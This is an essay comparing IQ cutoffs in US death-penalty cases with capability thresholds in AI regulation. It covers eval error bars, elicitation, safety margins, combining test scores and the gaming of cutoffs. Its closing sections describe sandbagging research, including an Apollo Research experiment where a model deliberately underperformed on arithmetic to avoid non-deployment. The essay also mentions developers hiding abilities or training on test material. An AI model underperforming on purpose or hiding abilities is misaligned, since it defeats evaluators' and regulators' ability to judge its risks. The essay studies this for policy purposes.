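If missing a danger and restricting a model needlessly are equally bad, a regulator should act when the model is more likely than not to be over the line. If missing a danger is nine times as bad, the regulator should act when the probability that the model is over the line is above 10%.

The same formula applies to a prisoner if C1 is the harm of sparing someone who does not qualify and C2 is the harm of executing someone who does. A preponderance standard then treats the two mistakes as equally bad, which few legislators would defend openly. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. He was writing about guilt, not punishment, but a 1-to-10 ratio of C1 to C2 gives a threshold probability of 1/11, or 9%. On a test with an SEM of 3, that corresponds to a score of almost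 exactly 74.

Every confidence level implies a ratio between the harms of the two possible errors. Exempting every prisoner whose 95% range reaches 70 means acting on a probability as low as 2.5% that the true score is 70 or below, as if a wrongful execution were 39 times as bad as a wrongful exemption. With the 68% range, the ratio is about five. Alito was therefore right that choosing the level is a value judgement, which he would leave to legislatures, but he was wrong to treat 50% as neutral, because it assumes that the two errors are equally bad.

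The formula also supports the low bar that the Court set in *Hall*. At that stage the state is deciding only whether to hold a fuller hearing. A needless hearing takes some weeks of a court's time, which is so much less serious than a wrongful execution that a hearing is justified even at a probability of 2 or 3%.

### Error bars on an AI test

Suppose that a law requires safeguards for any model that can complete at least 60% of a certain kind of hacking task, and that a model succeeds in 54 of 100 runs. The standard error of the success rate is:

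√(0.54 × 0.46 / 100) = 0.05

The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate, from about 44% to 64%, so it includes the 60% line. The chance that the true rate is at or above the line is about 11%. Given this same evidence, a regulator who thinks a false alarm and a missed danger are equally bad should not act on the model, while one who thinks a missed danger is nine times as bad should act, though only by a narrow margin.

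An AI tester can often run a model on the same test 400 times in a day, which a court cannot do with a prisoner. If the model still succeeds 54% of the time, the range shrinks to between 49% and 59%, and the chance that it is over the line falls below 1%.

This works only if the runs are independent. If the tester ran ten tasks ten times each, and the model always solved some and never solved the others, the 100 runs contain about as much information as ten. Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that testers correct for groups of related questions, and reported that the corrected standard error on popular benchmarks could be more than three times the uncorrected one. If the standard error is three times as large, the range around 54% extends from about 25% to 83%, and the result is of little use for judging whether the model has reached a 60% line. Testers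 can fix this by writing more tasks, which is much slower than rerunning the old ones.

### Weak elicitation

More runs also cannot correct for poor elicitation, because it makes the score too low in every run. Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance, for instance by giving it better instructions, more time, software tools or some extra training. Tom Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed such improvements and found that most raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have.

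This error almost always makes the score too low, because poor instructions can hide an ability the model has, while good ones cannot give it an ability it lacks. A model can score too high for other reasons, such as having seen the answers in training. Suppose that attackers with better tools could get a success rate ten percentage points higher than the testers did. The model's measured rate of 54% would then be 64% for the attackers, and the chance that it is over the line would rise from 11% to nearly 80%. Testers who had run the model 400 times would have been almost certain, wrongly, that it was under the line.

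The Texas court similarly argued that Moore's score understated his ability because he was depressed and not trying. The Supreme Court was right to reject an adjustment of unknown size that would have taken away his protection. The case for adjusting upwards is much stronger for AI, because testers can estimate the size of the effect by improving their methods and testing again, and because the adjustment protects people outside the company. The possibility that a model or its developer holds back on purpose is a separate problem.

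The practical remedy is a safety margin, a warning level set below the real threshold. In the example, the tester would start at 60%, subtract 10 points to allow for better elicitation, and subtract about 6 more (1.28 standard errors) to keep the chance of missing a dangerous model at 10%. The warning level would then be about 44%. Many models that reached it would turn out to be harmless, which is acceptable if the warning leads only to more careful tests.

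Anthropic built a margin of this kind into its first policy in 2023. It planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase short of the dangerous level. A model that narrowly passed one test would therefore be tested again before it had used up the margin. Google DeepMind's alert levels serve the same purpose. In 2025, its Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for cyberattacks but, in the company's judgement, not the threshold itself.

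### Acting on doubt

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 because it could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold that required them. Its policy at the time was to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless staff could show that it was far enough below. They had been able to show this for every earlier model. They could still rule out that Opus 4 needed the next level of protection, ASL-4.

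Two months later OpenAI did much the same. It treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run software for its user, as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. The company's warning about Astra in August 2026 rested on the same kind of doubt.

These decisions put the burden of proof on the developer, which would gain from a finding of low ability. A prisoner with an *Atkins* claim also gains from such a finding and has to prove it. But if doubt remains, the prisoner may be executed, whereas the developer has to run some filters and guard its files more carefully. The EU's law requires the developer to show that a model above the compute threshold is an exception, and requires the Commission to make the case for including a model below it.

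Company policies do not say how unlikely a threshold crossing must be before staff can rule it out, so the standard can change between decisions without anyone noticing. For example, Anthropic's uncertain judgement that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its second biological threshold sounds closer to "probably not" than to "we can rule it out". The decision may have been right, since the protections at stake were more demanding, but outsiders cannot tell what probability Anthropic had in mind.

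A better policy would set a separate probability threshold for each restriction. A filter that blocks a few questions about pathogens barely affects ordinary users. If missing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as running the filter needlessly, the company should switch it on at a probability of 1%. Halting a large training run is far more disruptive. If missing a dangerous model is only three times as bad as halting the run needlessly, the company should wait until the probability passes 25%. C2, the harm from missing a dangerous model, should include only the harm that the restriction would prevent. A filter that a determined attacker can easily get around prevents less harm, so the company should require a higher probability before using it.

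The formula stops being useful if the danger is large enough. A regulator who thought a missed danger 999 times as bad as a restriction would act at a probability of 0.1%, and uncertainty about elicitation alone usually exceeds that. The regulator would therefore restrict every reasonably capable model, regardless of its test results.

Precaution also weakens a company's incentive to find out whether its model crosses the line. OpenAI took 25 days to resolve its doubt about Astra and give a definite rating, but the evidence came from hacking tests, which are quick. A trial of whether novices can do laboratory work takes months, and a company that has already switched on its safeguards has little reason to pay for a trial that might show it did not need them.

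## How should conflicting scores be combined?

A confidence interval shows the uncertainty in one score, but most prisoners with an Atkins claim have several scores, which seldom agree. AI developers likewise run many tests on each model. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide how courts should combine IQ scores but dropped the case in May 2026 without deciding. The composite score is the formula with the best statistical basis, though it requires figures that may not exist for old tests. A composite score would be a poor guide for AI thresholds, because a model that is harmless in chemistry can still be dangerous in hacking.

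### Five scores in Alabama

An Alabama court sentenced Joseph Smith to death for a 1997 murder. He scored 75 and 74 on intelligence tests at school in 1979 and 1982, 72 before his trial in 1998, 78 on a test given by his own expert in 2014, and 74 on one given by the state's expert in 2017. Alabama requires a prisoner to prove an IQ of 70 or below, and none of Smith's scores is that low. A federal judge nevertheless found him intellectually disabled, according to the opinions in the Supreme Court's *Hamm, Commissioner, Alabama Department of Corrections v. Smith* (2026).

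Alabama's courts had rejected Smith's claim without a hearing. In 2015 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered that the claim be reconsidered, and the trial judge then heard three experts. The state's expert thought Smith's real ability was in the low average range and that his uneven results across the parts of his test pointed to a learning disability. Smith's main expert thought the same five scores, read alongside his schoolwork and poor planning, were consistent with intellectual disability. The judge called it a "close case", then considered the evidence about Smith's daily life, and ruled for him in 2021.

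The Eleventh Circuit upheld the ruling in 2023 but wrote that Smith needed to prove only that the lower end of his range was 70 or less. In November 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court set aside that decision and asked whether the lowest score had decided the case. Ten days later the Eleventh Circuit replied that it had taken a "holistic approach". Alabama appealed again, and the Supreme Court heard arguments in December 2025. On 21 May 2026 it dismissed the case in one sentence, which left the ruling for Smith in place.

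Justice Sotomayor defended the dismissal because nobody had argued about methods at trial. No expert, including the state's, had combined the scores with a formula, and she knew of no legislature or appeals court that required one. Justice Alito answered that Smith had the burden of proof and that the Court had specifically asked for briefs on this question. Three other justices joined the part of Alito's dissent that lists acceptable methods.

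The two sides also disagreed about how often the problem comes up. Smith's lawyers found 43 cases since 2014 in which courts evaluated several IQ scores, and Alito counted 56 by including 13 that courts may have decided on other grounds.

### What each method gives

The table applies the main proposals to Smith's scores. It assumes an SEM of 3 for every test.

| Method | Result for Smith | Does it reach 70? |
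|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the lowest score (one SEM) | 69 | Yes |
| Highest score | 78 | No |
| Mean | 74.6 | No |
| Median | 74 | No |
| Overlap of the five 95% ranges | 72.1 to 77.9 | No |
| Composite score | About 72 to 73 | Its 95% range may or may not |
| Expert judgement of all the evidence | The experts disagreed | The trial judge found for Smith |

If a court uses the lower end of the lowest score's range, each extra test makes it easier to qualify. A man whose true score is 75 needs to score 73 or lower to bring his range down to 70. He has about a 25% chance of doing so on one test and about a 77% chance of doing so at least once in five. Alito imagined a pupil who takes a test every year and scores 100 five times, in the 90s five times, in the 80s once and 71 once. Under this rule, a court would have to ignore the other eleven scores and go on to evidence about the pupil's daily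 life. According to the Congressional Research Service, the federal government also urged the Court to reject a "one-low-score rule", and by 2024 even the Eleventh Circuit had disowned it.

Alabama suggested that a court could instead look only at the highest score. Alito did not go that far, but thought high scores deserved more weight because anxiety, lack of sleep and faking all lower a score. He quoted a psychiatrist who saw "no reason why" a test would overestimate anyone, but lucky guesses, practice on earlier tests and old norms can also raise one's score. The highest-score rule also has the same statistical fault as the lowest-score rule. A man whose true score is 68 has about a 25% chance of scoring above 70 on one test and a 77% chance of doing so at least once in five.

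In a brief supporting Smith, the American Psychological Association (2025) called both the highest-score and lowest-score methods unsound. The justices also seemed doubtful. Law360's *High Court Mulls IQ Standards In Death Penalty Cases* reported that Chief Justice Roberts told Alabama's lawyer that his approach might look "a little results-oriented".

Alabama also suggested looking for the overlap between the ranges around each score. Psychologists check for overlap because a lack of it suggests that something went wrong with a test. But the overlap is a bad estimate of the true score, since it gets narrower as the scores disagree more. If Smith had scored 75 on all five tests, the overlap would run from 69.1 to 80.9 and include 70. Scores of 72 and 78 narrow it enough to exclude 70, even though their disagreement should make a court less certain.

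Averaging the scores reduces random error. Alabama argued in its petition that "five scores are more accurate than one" (Alabama Department of Corrections, 2025), which is correct for this kind of error. If the errors are independent, the SEM of an average of five scores is 3/√5, or about 1.3 points, instead of 3. Psychologists object to the mean because it is on the wrong scale.

### Why a composite is lower than the average

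An IQ score is a rank, and an average of ranks can understate how unusual a person's overall performance is. The American Psychological Association gives the example of a decathlete who comes second in every event. His average rank is second, but he will most likely win the gold medal because nobody else will have done so well in all ten. Similarly, scoring in the mid-70s on five different tests is rarer than scoring in the mid-70s on one.

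A composite score measures how rare the whole set of results is. It requires r, the correlation between the tests. If every pair of the n tests has the same correlation:

composite = 100 + (sum of each score's distance from 100) / √(n + n(n − 1)r)

Smith's scores are 25, 26, 28, 22 and 26 points below 100, a total of 127. Suppose every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.85. We then divide the total by √(5 + 20 × 0.85) = √22, or 4.69, and subtract the result from 100. This gives a composite of about 72.9, which is 1.7 points below the mean score of 74.6.

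The gap arises because averages vary less than single scores. If psychologists gave these five tests to a large group and averaged each person's results, the averages would have a standard deviation of about 14.1 points instead of 15. Smith's average is 25.4 points below 100, or 1.81 of these smaller standard deviations. On the usual scale, 1.81 standard deviations below 100 is a score of 72.9.

Many people with psychological training do not know that combining imperfectly correlated scores gives a result further from the mean than their average. *Beyond Simple Averaging* (Weber, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey about a client who scored one, two and three standard deviations above the mean on three tests that correlate at 0.5 with each other. The right answer is an IQ of about 137. Of the 75 participants who knew how the IQ scale works, 58 gave the plain average of 130, and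 none mentioned the correlation. Nearly all the people recruited were students, so practising psychologists may do better. The same mistake can occur within a single test, and *IAP Applied Psychometrics 101 Report #10* (2011) warns that psychologists who average a person's subtest scores risk incorrect diagnoses.

By contrast, a true score estimated from one low test score is closer to 100 than the score itself, because a low score probably includes some bad luck. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation (2025), which supports the death penalty in this case, calculated that a lone score of 75 implies a true score of about 76.1. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out over five tests, so the same correction would raise Smith's composite only from 72.9 to about 73.2, which is still below the average of his five scores.

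The two corrections are easy to confuse. Sotomayor cited a professional body's argument that when several scores are all near 70, "regression to the mean" makes the true score likely to be even lower. That term usually means the pull towards 100. The professional body was right that the combined estimate should be lower than the scores suggest, but the reason is that averages vary less than individual scores.

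### The missing correlation

Like any IQ score, a composite has a range of error. If the errors on the five tests are independent, its SEM is 3 × √5 / 4.69, or about 1.4 points. The table shows how the 95% range in this example depends on the assumed correlation.

| Correlation between tests | Composite | 95% range | Chance that the true score is 70 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 72.3 | 69.4 to 75.2 | 6% |
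| 0.85 | 72.9 | 70.1 to 75.7 | 2% |
| 0.90 | 73.5 | 70.8 to 76.3 | 1% |

Alito would let a court reject a claim if the composite's range stays above 70. Smith would therefore lose at once if the correlation were 0.85 but could go on to other evidence if it were 0.80, with the outcome changing at about 0.84.

Nobody knows whether the average correlation between Smith's five tests is above or below 0.84. The tests make ten pairs. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation found a published correlation of 0.88 between the children's test he took at school and the adult test he took in 1998, and one of 0.90 between the two most recent tests. It found none for the six pairs that combine one of the three older tests with one of the two newer ones. If the school test, which he took twice, has a correlation of 0.90 with itself, those six correlations would have to average about 0.81 or more to keep the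 range above 70. Scores from childhood and middle age might well be less closely correlated than that.

Because of the gap, the foundation calculated separate composites for the older and newer tests. The estimated true score was 73.3 (range 70 to 77) for the older tests and 75.7 (range 72 to 79) for the newer ones. The American Psychological Association objected that the foundation had assumed a perfect correlation between the two sittings of the school test. This was a mistake, but it made little difference, since a correlation of 0.90 lowers the estimate for the older tests only to about 73.0.

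The foundation's other calculation has a more serious problem. It starts with the whole population's bell curve, updates it after each of Smith's scores, and ends with an estimated true score of 74.9 and only a 0.01% chance that he qualifies, counting any true score below 70.5. This method assumes that all five tests measure exactly the same thing, apart from random error. If they did, tests with an SEM of 3 would correlate at about 0.96, well above the published figures. With a correlation of 0.85, the composite method gives him about a 4.5% chance of qualifying. The foundation offered its figures as an illustration rather than evidence, but they show how an unstated assumption can make a close case look certain.

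Weber and colleagues handle missing correlations sensibly, with a free calculator that lets a psychologist try a range of values and see how much the result moves. If no reasonable value changes the outcome, the court doesn't need the exact figure. In Smith's case, reasonable values lead to different outcomes, and an honest expert would have to tell the judge that.

Alito would instead use the median when a prisoner can't supply the correlations and the 95% ranges all overlap. One outlying score barely affects the median, and Weber and colleagues also suggest it when nothing is known about the correlations. But it is on the wrong scale for the same reason as the mean. Smith's median is 74, higher than any composite in the table, so a gap in the published research would count against the prisoner. A fairer fallback would be the composite at the lowest plausible correlation, at least when a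 court is deciding only whether to hear more evidence.

### Old norms matter more than the formula

The opinions in *Hamm* do not correct any of Smith's scores for the age of the test norms. The test he took in 1998 was published in 1981, so Flynn's rule of deducting 0.3 points a year would lower his score of 72 to about 67. He took the other four tests between five and 11 years after they were published. Applying the rule to all five scores would deduct 15 points in total and lower the composite, calculated with a correlation of 0.85 between tests, from 72.9 to about 69.7.

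This too is only an illustration, and the rate is less certain for the newer tests. But switching from the mean to the composite, the adjustment the justices focused on in their opinions, lowers Smith's result by 1.7 points, while correcting for old norms lowers it by 3.2.

The correction also reduces how much other evidence Smith would need. On the uncorrected scores, the chance that his true score is 70 or below is between 2% and 6% for correlations of 0.80 to 0.85. To make a true score of 70 or below more likely than not, his difficulties in daily life would have to be at least 16 times as common among people at or below 70 as among people above it. Evidence about shopping and bank accounts is unlikely to be that strong, which supports Alito's view that the scores counted heavily against Smith. On the corrected scores, the chance is about even, so fairly modest evidence would be enough.

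### Expert judgement of the whole

Smith's lawyers and the American Psychological Association wanted courts to consider the scores together with everything else an expert knows. The association accepts the composite as one way to combine the scores, but never as the only basis for a diagnosis. Sotomayor and Alito cited the same page of the association's handbook, Sotomayor for its advice to interpret the full set of scores with clinical judgement and Alito for its support for the median.

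Judgement can account for things a formula leaves out. Some tests are short and cover few abilities. In one study the association cites, a few people's scores on a brief test and a full one differed by 50 points or more, and a formula that counted both equally would give a meaningless answer. An expert can also notice that an examiner made mistakes, or that a prisoner took the same test twice in a short time.

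The disadvantage is that nobody can check how much each fact counted. The trial judge admitted that Smith's case came down largely to which expert the court believed. Alito objected that this would turn such cases into battles of experts, although one of his own three methods lets an expert judge where the scores cluster. The experts' conclusions would be easier to check if they had to give a composite score and its assumptions first, then explain why they departed from it.

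### One alarming result among ten

AI regulators face the lowest-score problem in reverse, because a high result is the one that triggers a duty. Suppose that a law applies if any one of ten tests puts a model over a line, and that each test has a 5% chance of doing so wrongly for a harmless model. If the errors are independent:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

A regulator could make every test stricter, so that all ten together give a false alarm only 5% of the time. Each test would then need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. If scores follow a bell curve, a test that used to catch 80% of the models with a dangerous skill would catch only about 47%.

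Testing again is a better solution. Suppose a model that exceeds the threshold on one test takes a second, equally good test of the same skill, and the duty applies only if the model exceeds the threshold again. The chance of any false alarm across all ten skills drops to about 2.5%, and the two tests still catch 64% of the models with a given dangerous skill. A more thorough second test would catch more. Courts can rarely retest this way, because prisoners remember the questions and may have learned that a low score could help their case.

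These figures change if the tests share a fault. Ten tests that use the same software will tend to go wrong together, which lowers the chance of at least one false alarm from 40% towards 5%. But if the software prevents the model from doing its best, all ten may miss a danger. Adding an eleventh test of the same kind would help less than having another team write one from scratch.

### Why averages suit people better than models

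An average avoids most false alarms but can hide a dangerous skill. A model that completes 90% of hacking tasks and 20% of the tasks in each of nine other fields has an average of 27%. A law with a threshold of 40% for the average would not restrict this model, but it would restrict one that completed a mediocre 45% of the tasks in every field.

Regulators should combine scores only from tests of the same danger and set a separate threshold for each danger. Intellectual disability concerns a person's overall ability, so a good result on one test can reasonably offset a bad one on another. But a model's weak chemistry skills don't offset its strong hacking skills, because an attacker needs only the hacking. Weber and colleagues warn that a composite score can obscure differences between abilities, and that people should combine only tests of comparable things. A capability index can rank models,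 but a low index score shouldn't override a dangerous result on a specific test.

A plain average of several tests of the same skill is less misleading for AI than for people. The decathlon problem comes from averaging ranks, but AI scores can be success rates, which don't depend on how other models did. A model that completes 60% of one set of hacking tasks and 40% of another set of the same size has completed 50% of all the tasks.

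Alito's argument for giving more weight to high scores also works better for AI. Weak elicitation hides ability, so a tester who gets 30% with one set-up and 60% with another should generally believe the 60%. The exception is a model that has seen the answers in training. Testers must also allow for luck if they try many set-ups. If five set-ups are equally good and each result has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 6 points too high on average. Running the best set-up again on new tasks removes that bias.

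### How OpenAI weighed Astra's results

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set separate thresholds for different dangers, so a model's failure in one area cannot cancel its success in another. Within each area, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs all the test results together.

OpenAI's decision of 1 September 2026 to rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity is an example of this with tests of differing quality. Astra's perfect benchmark score was suspect because the model might have been exposed to some of the answers. OpenAI therefore added a test based on newer flaws and then expert-led attacks on well-defended software, each to address a weakness in the previous test.

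Averaging the scores would have discarded most of this information. It would have given the benchmark with the suspect answers as much weight as the experts' work, and a perfect score on old targets could have hidden a poor result on realistic ones. If any one test had been enough, the benchmark would have settled the rating before it was clear whether the answers had been memorised.

The UK's AI Security Institute added another kind of evidence in December, when Astra broke into the institute's simulated company network. A different team had built that test around a different task, so it was unlikely to share the faults of OpenAI's tests. The result therefore supported the rating more strongly than another OpenAI benchmark would have.

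Astra's results all agreed, so they don't show how OpenAI would handle a conflict. If the model had kept its perfect benchmark score but failed against the well-defended software, outsiders could not have predicted the rating, because the policy has no formula for weighing one result against another. Before testing starts, a company could remove much of that uncertainty by naming the test that comes closest to the threshold's definition. That test would decide the rating unless the company published a reason to distrust it, and a high score on any other test would require further testing.

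## How are cutoffs gamed?

People game a cutoff when they benefit from a score on one side of it. A prisoner may do badly on an IQ test on purpose to avoid execution, and the usual methods of detecting this are least reliable for people who really are disabled. Recruiters and armed services benefit from high scores, so they have coached applicants and counted better results from later tests. Some prosecution experts have added points to defendants' scores because of the defendants' race. AI developers could use similar tactics in each case, and AI models can also hold back on tests. The death-penalty cases are the closest parallel because a prisoner, like a developer facing regulation, gains from a low score.

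### Prisoners who might fake a low score

Malingering means faking or exaggerating a disability for gain. Justice Scalia warned in his dissent in *Atkins* that people could easily feign the symptoms of intellectual disability. A defendant who fakes insanity may end up in a psychiatric hospital, but Scalia thought one who fakes intellectual disability "risks nothing at all".

The flood of claims he feared did not come. John Blume and colleagues reported in 2014 that fewer than 8% of death-row prisoners had made an Atkins claim in the first 11 years, and that about 55% of the claims had succeeded. Some of the prisoners who made claims may have been faking, but most prisoners with the same incentive never made one.

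The requirement that the disability begin in childhood also guards against faking, because a child who takes a test at school has no reason to score low to avoid execution. Joseph Smith's score before his trial was only two or three points below his school scores, so he is unlikely to have faked much of it. But many prisoners have no school scores, and courts must then judge whether an adult facing execution was trying on the test.

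### How effort tests work

Psychologists check for faking with effort tests, now usually called performance validity tests. *The Medicolegal Implications of Functional Neurological Disorder* traces them to compensation claims for brain injuries. In *Proposal for a new tool assessing validity performance in forensic neuropsychological testing*, Panico, Fonzo and colleagues (2025) give the basic design rule that the tasks should be easy enough for people with real impairments, but hard enough that nobody recognises them as a check on effort.

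The Test of Memory Malingering is a well-known test for faked memory problems. The examiner shows a person 50 simple drawings and then a series of pairs, asking which drawing in each pair the person has seen before. Most people with brain injuries do well, so the examiner treats a score below 45 as a warning that the person may be faking.

A score well below chance is much stronger evidence. Someone who remembered nothing and guessed every time would get about 25 of the 50 pairs right, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.5. Guessing produces a score of 17 or lower less than 2% of the time. A person who scores that low probably knew many of the right answers and avoided them.

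Few people who fake a disability score below 18, so examiners rely on higher pass marks, such as 45. A score between 18 and 44 could come from faking, exhaustion, confusion or a severe disability. Critics also dislike the name "effort test", because faking a disability convincingly can take a lot of effort.

### False alarms among people with real disabilities

*The Bay Area Verbal Learning Test (BAVLT)*, a study of a memory test, reports that the test's signs of malingering identified 80% of people who were faking and cleared 80% of honest people who had done badly. How strongly a positive result suggests faking therefore depends on how many people fake. *Cognitive Underperformance in a Mixed Neuropsychiatric Sample* estimates that 10% to 30% of adults assessed by psychologists for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) gave results that were not credible.

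Suppose that 20 of 100 people are faking. With the error rates above, the test flags 16 of them and 16 of the 80 honest people, so half of those flagged are honest.

False alarms are likely to be more common among people with serious impairments. In the BAVLT study, a patient with a severe brain injury showed two of the signs of malingering, and *Computerized Analysis of Verbal Fluency* also predicts many more false alarms among such patients. In 2008, Andy Dean and colleagues gave effort tests to 189 clinic patients who were not suing anyone or claiming disability benefits, and so had no obvious reason to fake. Patients with IQs of 70 to 79 failed 17% of the tests, compared with 44% for those with IQs of 60 to 69 and about 60% for those with IQs of 50 to 59. Every patient with an IQ below 70 failed at least one test.

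If an effort test wrongly flags 44% of honest people, the earlier example would have 16 correct flags and about 35 false ones. Failing a single effort test is therefore poor evidence against the people whom *Atkins* protects. Passing one is more informative, because it suggests that the person was trying. Examiners still need some check. *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* warns that a clinician who misses an invalid result may diagnose an impairment that the person does not have.

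A judge may suspect poor effort without a test of effort, as the Texas court did in *Moore v. Texas* when it disregarded the lower part of the error range around Moore's IQ score. The U.S. Supreme Court (2017) ruled that a court cannot end a case by disregarding part of the range because it suspects the test-taker's motives, but a court can still reject a whole score if it has good evidence that the score is invalid.

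### Who gains from a second test

People usually do better when they repeat an intelligence test, because the tasks are familiar. The publisher of the Wechsler adult test retested about 300 people on the fourth edition after an average of three weeks, and their IQ scores rose by about 4 points.

This practice effect helps whichever side wants a high score, which in an Atkins case is the prosecution. A prisoner whose true score is 68, on a test with an SEM of 3, has about a 25% chance of scoring above 70 the first time. If practice adds 4 points, his chance on a second test soon afterwards is about 75%. Neither he nor the examiner has to do anything dishonest for this to happen. A longer wait or a different test reduces the effect, though some benefit from having taken any such test may remain.

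### Recruiters who coached applicants

Military recruiters need applicants to score high enough to enlist, and some Marine recruiters coached them. Bill Sims, who found the error in the military's conversion table in the 1970s, also worked out a way to identify these recruiters. According to CNA, the Marine Corps was then able to end the coaching.

Analysts can detect coaching by estimating an applicant's entrance score from parts of the test battery that do not count towards it. Coached applicants tend to score higher than estimated. Suppose the gap between actual and estimated scores has a standard deviation of 10 points, and one recruiter's 40 applicants beat their estimates by an average of 5. The standard error of that average is 10/√40, or about 1.6 points, so the excess is more than three standard errors. Analysts can use this as evidence against the recruiter, but it doesn't prove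 that any particular applicant cheated, because honest scores also vary.

### Scores counted after a preparatory course

More recently, the Army and Navy have benefited from higher scores by teaching low-scoring recruits. In July 2022 the Army authorised a preparatory course for people who fell short of its standards. The academic part took people who scored between the 16th and 30th percentiles on the AFQT (Category IV). They enlisted first, then studied arithmetic, reading and vocabulary for up to 90 days, and could retake the test up to three times. Those who reached the 31st percentile went on to basic training. The Navy started a three-week academic course in January 2024.

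Congress limits Category IV to 4% of each service's recruits in a year unless the Secretary of Defense approves more, and a share above 10% brings extra duties. Both services stopped counting people as Category IV if their scores improved enough during the preparatory course. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *The DoD's Calculation and Reporting of Future Servicemember Preparatory Course Graduates* (2025) concluded that this broke the law, which requires services to use scores from before enlistment for the count.

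The Navy enlisted 24,388 recruits in fiscal year 2025 through 31 March, of whom 2,763 (11.3%) were in Category IV when they enlisted. The Navy calculated 7.2%, or about 1,000 fewer people. The Inspector General found that the Army's true share was also above 10% but did not publish an exact figure.

Even 7.2% was well over the 4% limit, yet the Navy had not asked for that year's approval. By the end of June, both services were over 4%. Neither had asked for approval, because they were waiting for more recruits to finish the courses before settling their final numbers.

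The difference between 7.2% and 11.3% also mattered because the second limit is 10%. A service above that limit must run a course that meets conditions set by Congress and report on the course's results before it may count the improved scores. By counting them earlier, a service could stay below 10% and never have to submit the report. The Pentagon's personnel office had told the services to count scores this way in May 2024 and again in February 2025.

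The way the Army ran its retests made the higher scores harder to trust. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Army's Future Soldier Preparatory Course* (2025) found that some trainees retook the test after only seven days, although the Army's rule was a six-month wait. Until February 2024 the course used only one version of the test, and trainees repeating the course mixed with new arrivals and could tell them what they remembered. Drill sergeants who held study sessions also supervised the tests. An ordinary applicant whose score rises by 20 points or more must take another test to confirm the gain, but the Army did not require this of trainees in the course.

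The Pentagon rejected the main recommendation. It argued that the law limits "original enlistments" but does not require the use of a recruit's first score, and that nothing prohibits a second test. It added that higher scores open more jobs to recruits, and that continuing to count successful graduates as Category IV would undermine the purpose of the course.

This reply holds only if the training improved the recruits. That is plausible, since people can learn arithmetic and vocabulary in a few weeks, and the Inspector General agreed that such courses are useful. But a higher score after repeated tests is weak evidence of learning. A recruit who has learned nothing and has a 25% chance of reaching the 31st percentile on each attempt has a 58% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. To separate learning from luck and practice, the Army could have given graduates a new version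 of the test under outside supervision and then followed their progress in the service, as Boyer did with the Navy's recruits of 1977.

The journalist Eve Sampson reported that the Army later narrowed the course, and recruits can now use it to improve either their test scores or their fitness, but not both. This change does not settle which score the law counts.

### Points added because of race

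Some prosecution experts have changed defendants' scores after the test. *IQ, Intelligence Tests, "Ethnic Adjustments" and Atkins* (Sanger, 2015) describes cases in which they argued for adding points, generally five to 15, to the IQ scores of Black and Latino defendants. In a Texas case, an expert raised a score from 62 to 70 to match what he called "Mexican norms". A federal appeals court upheld the defendant's death sentence in 2013, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

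The experts argue that members of some minority groups score lower on average because of biased tests and other influences, so their scores understate their ability and would be unfair to use unadjusted. In other settings this argument might help a minority applicant get a job or a place at school, but in a death-penalty case it helps the state execute the defendant.

Sanger, a defence lawyer, objects to adjusting test scores for race because a group average cannot show that a test understated one person's ability. He also argues that childhood poverty, abuse and trauma can lower ability itself as well as test scores. People who grew up in those conditions are more common on death row than elsewhere, so the adjustment may raise the scores of people whose disability is real. Finally, he objects on constitutional grounds that the state would be using race to decide whom it may execute.

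His first objection is enough on its own. An examiner who suspects that poor English or an unfamiliar task lowered a man's score can give him a more suitable test. Adding the same number of points for everyone of the man's race doesn't show whether either of these affected his score. The effect of adding points is also large. Adding five points to every score would cut the share of people at or below 70 from about 2.3% to about 1%, and adding 15 would cut it to about 0.1%.

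Correcting for old norms also changes a score after the test, but it applies to everyone who took the same edition in the same year. It still compares the defendant with the whole population, while an ethnic adjustment uses a smaller group chosen for that defendant. *Moore v. Texas May Spell the End of Ethnic Adjustment* expresses Sanger's hope that the Supreme Court's strict reading of IQ ranges in 2017 would help end ethnic adjustments, but the Court did not rule on them. California banned them by law in 2020.

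### The same incentives in AI

The table sorts these cases by who gains and gives the nearest AI equivalent of each.

| Who gains, and how | Human case | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The test-taker gains from a low score | A prisoner fakes a disability | A model or its developer hides an ability |
| An institution gains from a high score | Recruiters coach applicants | A developer trains a model on test material |
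| An institution gains by choosing when to measure | The Army and Navy count a score from after the course | A developer improves a model after the stage that a limit covers |
| One side gains by choosing the comparison | Prosecution experts use norms for one ethnic group | A developer chooses the text used to measure loss |

Practice effects have no direct equivalent in AI testing. A tester can start each run with a fresh copy of the model that has no memory of earlier runs, so retesting does not raise its score unless the questions or answers get into its training data.

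### Models that hide an ability

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. In the research that established the term for AI, Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that models could do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while doing well on general ones. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI "scheming", points out that the researchers had told the models to answer wrongly.

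The review also describes a more worrying experiment, which Apollo Research ran in 2024. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics but told it that nobody would deploy it if it got more than half of its answers right. It did worse than it did without that information, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on simple arithmetic fell from 99% to 34%. These results show that a model can hide an ability when it has a reason to, but not how often models do so in ordinary safety tests, where no one has supplied the reason.

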